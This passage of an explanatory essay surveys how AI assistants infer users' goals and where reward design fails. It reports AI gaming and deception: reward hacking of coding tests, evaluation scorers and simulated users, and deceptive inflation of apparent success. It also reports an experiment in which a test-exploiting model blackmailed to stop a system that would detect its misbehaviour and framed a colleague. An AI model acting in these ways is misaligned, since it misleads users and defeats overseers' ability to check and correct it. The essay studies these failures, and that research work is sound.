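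Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better than an optimal one because the rater overestimates its work more than she would overestimate the optimal assistant's. A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, overjustification. If she assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, it learns to write long progress reports, even though she dislikes reading them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

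They prove that, under fairly general conditions, at least one of these problems must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It compares a policy that is best according to the ratings but not actually best with one that is actually best but not according to the ratings.

If designers knew what the rater would believe on seeing each log, they could correct for those beliefs. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because ratings may not contain the necessary information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so designers can't tell from the rater's choices how she values each way of succeeding. Real raters' beliefs also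 differ, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Both problems are specification failures, since the learned reward differs from the true one. An assistant that shared the human's true reward would gain nothing by merely looking good, but it might still hide things from her. In the assistance games that Emmons and colleagues studied, an assistant could have reason to limit what the human sees in order to signal something it knows, to learn her preferences from how she then chooses, or to prevent the worse decisions she would make with more information. In the last case, it might hide forty harmless warnings from a user who would otherwise panic and uninstall the program. A user who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs about what happened, but few users know the policy.

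### A judge in place of the user's verdict

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing RLHF with an assistance game for language models. Designers would collect many written task descriptions and draw one for each conversation. A language model would read the description and play the user, while the assistant would see only the messages. At the end, another language model would compare the conversation with the description and decide whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, tests could replace the description, and some could be hidden even from the simulated user.

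They expect a reward that depends on the whole conversation to encourage clarifying questions. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts invoices by date, and she is equally likely to use either of two date formats. If the conversation ends once the assistant delivers a program, the expected reward for guessing the format is 0.5. The reward for asking first is 0.95 if the extra turn reduces the reward by 5%. In Minecraft, by contrast, asking about a doubtful block had no benefit because the user could remove it.

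The assistant would also have less reason to deceive the simulated user. If it persuaded the user that a broken program worked, the judge could still mark the task as incomplete. Hidden tests would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

The table compares the incentives for the invoice program. Its entries follow from how each reward is calculated and are not experimental results.

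| What the assistant does | Reward from the user's rating | Reward from a judge with the task description | Reward from hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a broken program works | Gains if she believes it | Gains if the judge accepts the claim | Gains nothing |
| Flatters the user | Gains if she enjoys it | Gains only if it sways the judge | Gains nothing |
| Asks which date format she uses | Gains if she likes the result enough to forgive the delay | Gains if the answer improves the program | Gains if the tests depend on the format |
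| Writes a program that fails on unusual dates | Loses only if she notices | Loses only if the judge notices | Loses only if a test includes such a date |
| Asks twenty tedious questions | Loses | Loses only if the description values her time | Loses nothing |

A judge has advantages over a user because it is told what the task was and has no bad habits for the assistant to encourage. But a judge's verdict is still an opinion, like the user's approval, whereas the Minecraft reward was a count of blocks. Lang and colleagues' analysis covers any rater with a partial view, so a judge that reads only the conversation would be no better than the user at spotting a failed booking. It would need access to the booking records.

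The judge could also be easier to exploit than a group of people. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about which paid rater will assess it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. If one judge scores every training conversation, a trick that works on that judge will keep working.

Even if the judge is always right, training doesn't determine which goal the assistant learns, because "do what this user wants" and "produce what the judge would accept" earn the same reward. The two goals may lead to different behaviour with a real user, who has no written description and whose conversation no judge will read. An assistant that had learned to satisfy judges would then be a case of goal misgeneralisation, even if it had been trained on the true shared reward.

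### Assistants trained on hidden tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues do not appear to have published a language-model version of their method by October 2026, but other groups have trained assistants with many of the same components.

In *SWEET-RL* (2025), a language model plays a collaborator who can see a finished program or web page that the assistant can't. The assistant has to find out what the collaborator wants. The score measures how closely the assistant's product matches the hidden original, so it doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user has the answer to a maths problem, the full specification of a program or an author's notes, while the assistant sees only the opening request. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) also trains agents with simulated users and evaluates finished software changes with unit tests.

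Some results are encouraging. *CollabLLM* (2025) used simulated conversations to estimate each reply's long-term contribution, and rewarded the assistant based on that estimate. Task performance was on average 18.5% higher than the baselines. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask a simulated user about incomplete programming requests before starting work. The model matched GPT-5, reaching 88% of the performance possible with complete instructions, and asked 41% fewer questions. Asking more questions often brought no improvement or made the results worse.

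These results support the claim that such training can teach an assistant to ask useful questions. They measure task success, satisfaction, time and the number of questions, so they are not evidence for the claim about deception.

The experiment by Suh and colleagues, whose judges knew the user's hidden intent, is the closest match to the version with a judge. Real people liked the assistant trained with a plain role-playing user no better than the untrained one, so a judge that knows the task evidently can't make up for an unrealistic simulated user.

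An assistant can also exploit the simulated user instead of the judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for the information it obtained. The simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its hidden goal even when asked a vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add. The agent soon asked vague questions repeatedly, and the researchers then gave the simulated user stricter instructions during training. *When and What to Ask* (2026) has a similar safeguard, in which the simulated user reveals certain requirements only if the assistant explicitly asks about them.

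Rewarding an agent for information when the user wants a finished task is a specification failure. But a true shared reward might not have helped much. If a simulated user answers every vague question with exactly what the agent needs, asking vague questions is also an efficient way to complete the task. The problem here is in the human model, as it was for the assistant that took a user's silence as approval of its window panes.

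*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that benchmarks for tool-using agents typically give the simulated user the full task, though real users may not know all of it. Making simulated users more realistic can make the reward harder to define. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), researchers who simulate vaguer or more emotional users tend to replace a single measure of task success with dedicated reward models. Training can exploit these models too, because they are also approximations.

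### When exploiting the tests changes other behaviour

Hidden tests can have loopholes, and an assistant that learns to exploit them may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this by replicating a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and co-authors. They report that models in the original experiment learned to exploit weaknesses in coding tasks, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

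For the replication, Jose and Stastny trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on 103 programming problems. They made the tests wrong, so a correct program would fail, but left loopholes that let the model pass. The instructions hinted at these loopholes. In the runs where the model learned to use them, it used them nearly every time by the end of training.

The researchers then tested the model in situations unrelated to the programming problems. In one, a company is about to introduce a system that can detect the model's misbehaviour, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In another, the model can frame a colleague to gain influence. An automated auditor also scored the model for eight kinds of misbehaviour in other conversations. Models that had learned to exploit the tests misbehaved more, with combined scores of 0.25 to 0.36 in different runs.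 Runs where the model never learned the exploits showed no comparable increase.

Closing the loopholes prevented the problem, and so did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to exploit them, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that hadn't. Inoculation prompting may not be reliable, since Golechha and co-authors found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested in another replication.

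Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described exploiting tests as a way to help developers find weaknesses. Its answers then supported the practice, even when challenged. Yet after it learned the exploits, its misbehaviour scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model's answers about a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change the model.

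Researchers don't agree on what to call such failures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, while *AI Deception* (2025) treats a wrong reward and goal misgeneralisation as separate sources of deception. The distinction is useful here because the experiment involves both. Exploiting the tests is a specification failure, since the tests rewarded programs that nobody wanted. But no test rewarded blackmail, so the model's willingness to use it came from how it generalised. Shah and colleagues' strict definition wouldn't count this as goal misgeneralisation, because it requires a correct reward, which this model never had. With inoculation prompting, the same exploits earned the same reward but the model behaved differently elsewhere, so the reward alone didn't determine what it learned.

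Exploits of this kind also occur outside small experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI agents in a July hacking incident had worked together for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

A true shared reward would not have rewarded Jose and Stastny's model for exploiting the tests, and in their experiment closing the loopholes also prevented the wider misbehaviour. But developers have to find the loopholes first. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting when coding agents exploit tests. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Developers could therefore have a judge read the code as well as running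 hidden tests on it. But if they make the judge's verdict part of the reward, training will favour exploits the judge misses, much as the booking assistant learned subtler manipulation once a model screened its conversations.

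## Methods that tie a trained assistant more closely to the human's goal

Developers could keep an assistant's objective outside the network's weights and calculate it while the assistant is in use. AssistanceZero's search partly does this, but it depends on a prediction for every cell of a grid. Newer methods do this in ordinary language, with θ written as a sentence such as "the user means the 1947 film".

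### Inferring the goal during the conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proposes REVOIR, a method that needs no training of its own. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then rescales the scores to sum to one, giving a rough belief over θ.

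The model then writes some questions it could ask. For each question, it writes the answer that a user with each of the five intents would give. After each answer, the program updates the belief, drafts a reply to the original request and has the model score the reply against the possible intents. The value of asking the question is the average score minus a penalty for the exchange.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to the 1947 film and 0.4 to the 1994 remake, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering immediately about the 1947 film has an expected value of 0.6. If asking a question subtracts 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong answer and this also subtracts only 0.1, answering immediately is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should answer without asking.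 The Minecraft assistant had the same reason to build first and let the user remove mistakes.

The REVOIR experiments used a collection of ambiguous questions, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. REVOIR predicted the user's behavior with a different model and different instructions, so its predictions were imperfect. With the small Llama-3.1-8B model, answering immediately scored 0.49 out of 1, and an agent that could see the right answer and put it in its own words scored 0.62. REVOIR scored 0.54 with about two questions per conversation and 0.55 with between five and six. ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, also scored 0.54 but asked 3.8 questions, so REVOIR's main benefit with this model was saving the user time.

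When users could correct its answers, REVOIR at its most generous setting asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections. Most of the other methods asked more questions than they did when users couldn't correct them. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't have a similar effect. Above a low level of reasoning effort, it asked for very few clarifications.

The second test used a simulated kitchen, where the assistant cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users, and 49.5% without those examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

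The assistant's objective is explicit here, since a developer can read the five intents and their weights. But a language model supplied the list, the weights, the predicted answers and the scores. In the question-answering test, the same model supplied all four, so a meaning it fails to generate is likely to be missing from all of them. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user was inattentive and sometimes gave replies like "Just go with your best guess". However, those replies contain no false information. A user who misleads the assistant, or whose silence looks like approval, would be a harder test.

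Nine people also checked the simulated user and the judge. They agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer would satisfy the user in 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it rejected. The judge agreed with them in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers. The judge also deducted nothing for length, so Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering at once, scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions because it listed the actors from several versions.

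*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the human's goals change. Somebody planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that a guest can't eat dairy. In this version of the assistance game, θ is a set of goals that can grow or shrink, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has met. This removes the Minecraft game's assumption that the blueprint exists before play begins.

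The GOOD method has a language model propose sets of goals after each round of dialogue and drop the unlikely ones. In one variant, the model compares the sets in pairs and the program records wins and losses. A set with α points for wins and β for losses gets a score of α/(α + β), and the assistant acts on sets that score high with little variance. The scores rank the sets but aren't ordinary probabilities, because two wordings of the same goal can both win most of their comparisons.

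In at least one of its configurations, GOOD matched or beat two simpler assistants on shopping, household and coding tasks, mostly according to language-model judges. But the method can't find the right goal if it isn't among the candidates it ranks, as a smaller experiment shows. Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions and had the method pick the right answer from a list of candidate goals. When the list was certain to include the right answer, the pairwise method found it every time. When a model had to write the list itself, accuracy fell to 33.3%, compared with 36.7% for a model that answered the questions directly.

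### Reading one action as a deliberate signal

A run-time method also needs a model of how the human's actions depend on her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that a standard assumption about this can leave the human with no way to correct the robot, even when there are only two possible goals. In its example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human wants to build one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, then the robot places one. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong block earns −1.

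Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people act as if alone. Someone who wants A must then place a block at the side, while someone who wants B may start with either block and does each half the time. If the robot's prior belief in A is b and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this gives 0.33, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts its block on top. If the human had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side. The robot builds B either way, so a human who wants A can't get it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because even a perfectly rational person working alone would be indifferent between the two ways of starting B.

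The paper solves this by assuming that the human thinks about how the robot will react. She then starts at the side only if she wants A, and on top only if she wants B. She loses nothing by either choice, and the robot can be certain of her goal after one move. The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has actions of its own and the human loses nothing by signalling.

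The human has to follow the convention, though. Suppose 20% of users want A and everybody acts as if they were alone. The robot that expects signals satisfies all of the A users but misreads half of the B users, so the pair earns 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. The ordinary robot always builds B and earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If everybody signals, the ordinary robot still earns 1.6, while the robot that expects signals earns the full 2. That robot is easier to steer, but users have to learn how, and the paper tests it only on this example and not with people.

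The condition also rules out large games. If each goal needs its own action, there can't be more goals than actions, and the Minecraft game has over 20,000 actions but more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Conversation is a more promising setting because a sentence can distinguish far more goals than a block can. However, the procedure checks every goal in turn, so it would need a list of them.

### Training against the largest regret

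Anything that a network learns, including the user model in a run-time method, can still fail in situations that were rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues change which situations the training program uses. Ordinary training picks mazes from a fixed distribution and maximises the average reward. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π that solves

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ],

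where Λ is any distribution over mazes and G is the regret. An adversary chooses the mazes where the policy falls furthest short, and the policy learns from those.

In these mazes, the policy can see the whole layout, so an ideal policy has no regret in any of them. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore loses at most ε on average under every distribution of mazes. Training on the average gave a much weaker limit, ε/q, on the loss in a situation with probability q. Suppose the assistant that lost one block per house on average had instead seen the whole blueprint and come within one block of the minimax optimum. It would have lost at most one block per house by the water on average, rather than the entire house.

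The adversary looks for high regret rather than just low reward, for the same reason as the program that chose awkward partners in Overcooked. If it looked only for low reward, it would choose impossible mazes, where the mouse can't reach the cheese and the regret is zero.

In practice, the training program keeps a store of mazes and estimates the mouse's regret in each. It trains on mazes from the store, adds new ones, and keeps those with the highest regret. ACCEL, a more advanced version, also makes small random edits to stored mazes. For the best possible reward in a maze, the researchers used either the highest score the mouse had ever achieved there, which requires no special knowledge, or the true maximum, which can be calculated for a small maze but seldom elsewhere.

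The researchers tested three tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner; in the second, it was usually on a dish; and the third involved keys and chests. Training mazes for the third task usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. Test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that had learned to value keys wasted time collecting them. The researchers varied the share of training mazes in which the right and wrong goals called for different behavior, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

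Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until this share reached about 10%. In the dish task, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three tasks, even at 1 in 100,000.

However, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key task when it used the estimated maximum. A mouse rarely gets a high score by luck when there are only three chests, so the highest recorded score was too low and the program underestimated the regret. The adversary therefore selected other mazes. When training contained no revealing mazes, the methods could succeed only if the random edits could create one.

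In an assistance version, the adversary would vary both the goal and the user. It might choose a bridge as the goal, then a user who leaves wrong blocks in place, then both together. The Overcooked training already varied the partner in this way. But the guarantee is weaker for an assistant because it can't see θ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified bound for policies that observe only part of the state, which allows for the regret that even the best such policy can't avoid.

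The unavoidable part of the regret can be large. Suppose the robot in the first block game has to place its block before the human moves, and nine users in ten want a row. Building to the right earns 0.8 points on average, but falls 2 points short when the user wants a tower. Doing nothing always falls exactly 1 point short, and no policy has a smaller worst case, so an idle robot satisfies minimax regret. The same happens after the human has moved if the adversary can choose users who deliberately start in the wrong direction. Designers would have to limit the adversary to users the assistant could conceivably help, which requires a judgment about who those users are.

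Estimating regret might be easier in Minecraft than in the key task, because the performance of a network given the blueprint indicates roughly how much help was possible. The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare situations it finds. Edit distance is a suitable reward when someone wants a bridge finished, but if the person enjoys building alone, the adversary would lead the assistant to take over more of the work.

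### Testing on requirements held back from training

Developers who use any of these methods still need to test whether it worked on something they hadn't thought of. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating this as a sampling problem. They write down what people want as many separate requirements, each with a loss measure, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. One requirement for a building assistant might be that, for users who want a bridge, no more than 10% of the blocks are wrong. Developers train the assistant on some requirements and test it on others drawn from the same source.

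The Aligned-PAC framework is named after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical account of when success on a sample carries over to new examples. In Aligned-PAC, the sample consists of requirements as well as examples. Hazards can make up a large share of the requirements even if they rarely occur in use, and doing better than necessary on one requirement does not offset failure on another.

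Let r be the system's expected loss on a requirement and τ the threshold, both between 0 and 1. The risk R is the average of

[max(0, r − τ)]².

The misalignment gap is R over all the requirements in the source minus R over the training requirements. A large positive gap means the training results make the system look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, since a system that fails every requirement has no gap.

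To estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of their methods needs

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

fresh requirements and 1/ε examples of each, both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. The method also tests 3,506 random draws from the training requirements in the same way, for a total of 70,120 examples.

This takes a lot of work, and the answer is still coarse because the risk squares each violation. An assistant that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have a risk of 0.09, which is within the margin of error. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give another estimator that uses fewer examples, but they prove that the number of requirements must generally grow with 1/ε².

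A pass-or-fail check needs far fewer examples. It takes 2 ln(1/δ)/ε fresh requirements and ln 2/(2γ²) examples of each, where γ is the size of violation that matters. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. The system passes only if it meets every threshold in the sample. A system that violates more than 5% of all requirements (ε) by more than 0.1 (γ) has at most a 5% chance (δ) of passing. A good system may fail by chance if its loss is close to a threshold.

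This check has the considerable advantage of making no assumptions about how the network works or what goal it has learned. But its result applies only to requirements from the same source as those tested. If all 120 concern houses, passing them is no evidence about how the assistant handles bridges, and an AI system that writes the requirements may overlook the same problems as the assistant. The 5% of requirements that the assistant may violate could include the most important one. Developers who repair the assistant after a failure also need a fresh sample, since they used the old one to choose the repair.

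The paper also describes a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to requirements the system is failing to meet, then combines the resulting models. The method's guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. It remains an open question how many of these the system needs before it will also meet requirements it hasn't seen.

### Giving the user more control

Some researchers avoid inferring the user's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* aims instead to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. If a person can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If half of those outcomes become unreachable, it falls to 2 bits. In general, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the person's next actions and the state that follows, where mutual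 information measures how much the actions reveal about that state.

This is hard to calculate for a programmer at work, so the researchers use the predictability of her code as a shortcut. When the next lines are easy to predict, writing them herself gives her little influence over the result, so the assistant should write them and stop where she has a real choice.

The training program cuts human-written code at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the first two have a total probability of 0.81. Adding the third lowers the total to about 0.24, so the assistant learns to stop after two.

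In the 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time. They also accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The researchers also had another language model stand in for the programmer on difficult problems. That model solved more than twice as many at the first attempt with this assistant as with the best alternative.

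The human study is small, and it mainly measures whether people like working with the assistant rather than whether their programs improved. Still, it supports the idea that an assistant can be more helpful by guessing less. But people don't always want more control. For example, a smoker who asks for his cigarettes to be locked away wants fewer options. Predictable code can also be wrong for a particular user, and a Minecraft assistant trained this way would add the typical parts of a house, then wait.

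Empowering one person can reduce other people's options. If two neighbours share a plot and the assistant fences it off for its user, her options grow and her neighbour's shrink, but this counts as an improvement under an objective that measures only her empowerment. Adding up both neighbours' empowerment would avoid this result, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each person's options.

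### A test for the Minecraft assistant

Researchers could use the released AssistanceZero code to test fairly directly what its assistant learned. The candidate goals are the human's blueprint, the most typical house, the human's pattern, and avoiding removals. They would freeze the assistant's weights and replace the simulated human with a simple scripted one whose every move they control. They would run 200 games in each of four conditions, so any percentage of games measured in a condition would have a margin of error of at most seven percentage points.

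In the control condition, the scripted human builds ordinary test houses. The assistant usually contributes a quarter of the house. If it contributes much less here, the scripted human is too unlike the one the assistant trained with, and the other results would mean little.

The next condition varies only the order in which the human builds the same third of a house, either row by row or scattered, so the site looks identical when the assistant is first allowed to act. Researchers count how many of the assistant's next 20 blocks extend the human's last row. They compare only pairs of games in which the network predicts nearly the same blueprint, because the order can also be legitimate evidence about what the human wants.

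In the third condition, the human removes every block the assistant places, then puts the correct ones back herself. Researchers record how often the assistant builds as the game goes on and whether its predicted blueprint stays accurate.

In the last condition, the user builds a flat bridge deck and removes anything else. Researchers count the blocks that the assistant adds outside the deck and record the probability that the network gave each one just before the assistant placed it. A block with a probability below one half has a negative expected reward according to the network's prediction. The assistant may occasionally place such a block to see how the user reacts, so researchers use the rate of these blocks in ordinary houses as the baseline.

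If the assistant builds walls on the bridge because it predicts a house, researchers can rerun the games using the true deck instead of the prediction throughout the search. They should run several hundred simulations per move, since a short search mostly picks the moves that the policy head rates highly.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The assistant extends the last row much more often after row-by-row building | It continues the human's pattern |
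| It builds much the same after either order | Continuing the latest pattern is not its main goal |
| It keeps placing correct blocks although she removes them all | Avoiding removals is not its main goal |
| It stops building when she removes them all | Unclear: it may avoid removals, or may have learned that its blocks won't last |
| It predicts a bare deck and adds few other blocks | It follows the human's blueprint, at least for bridges |
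| It predicts a bare deck but adds walls | It builds typical houses, or has a habit that ignores its prediction |
| It predicts a house, and stops adding walls when given the true deck | Its belief was wrong, but its choices follow that belief |
| It still adds walls when given the true deck | The policy and value heads favour houses whatever the prediction |

The last two results call for different fixes. If the assistant's belief is wrong, designers need to train it on more varied blueprints or use a prior that allows for things other than houses. A better predictor won't help if the assistant ignores a correct belief, and designers would then have to change how the network chooses its actions.

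Whatever the outcome, four conditions can't cover everything people build. The same code could run the pass-or-fail check on 120 new kinds of structure and user, with 35 games for each. That would be 4,200 games, only about four times as many as in the original evaluation of a single assistant. Somebody other than the assistant's developers should list the 120 kinds before seeing any results.

Researchers could then retrain the assistant with bridges making up 0%, 0.01%, 1% and 10% of the blueprints, once with ordinary sampling and once with an adversary that selects for regret. If the maze results carry over, ordinary sampling will need far more bridges than the adversary will before the walls disappear. If walls persist even at 10% with both methods, the rarity of bridges can't be the whole explanation, and researchers could next examine the simulated human or the network.
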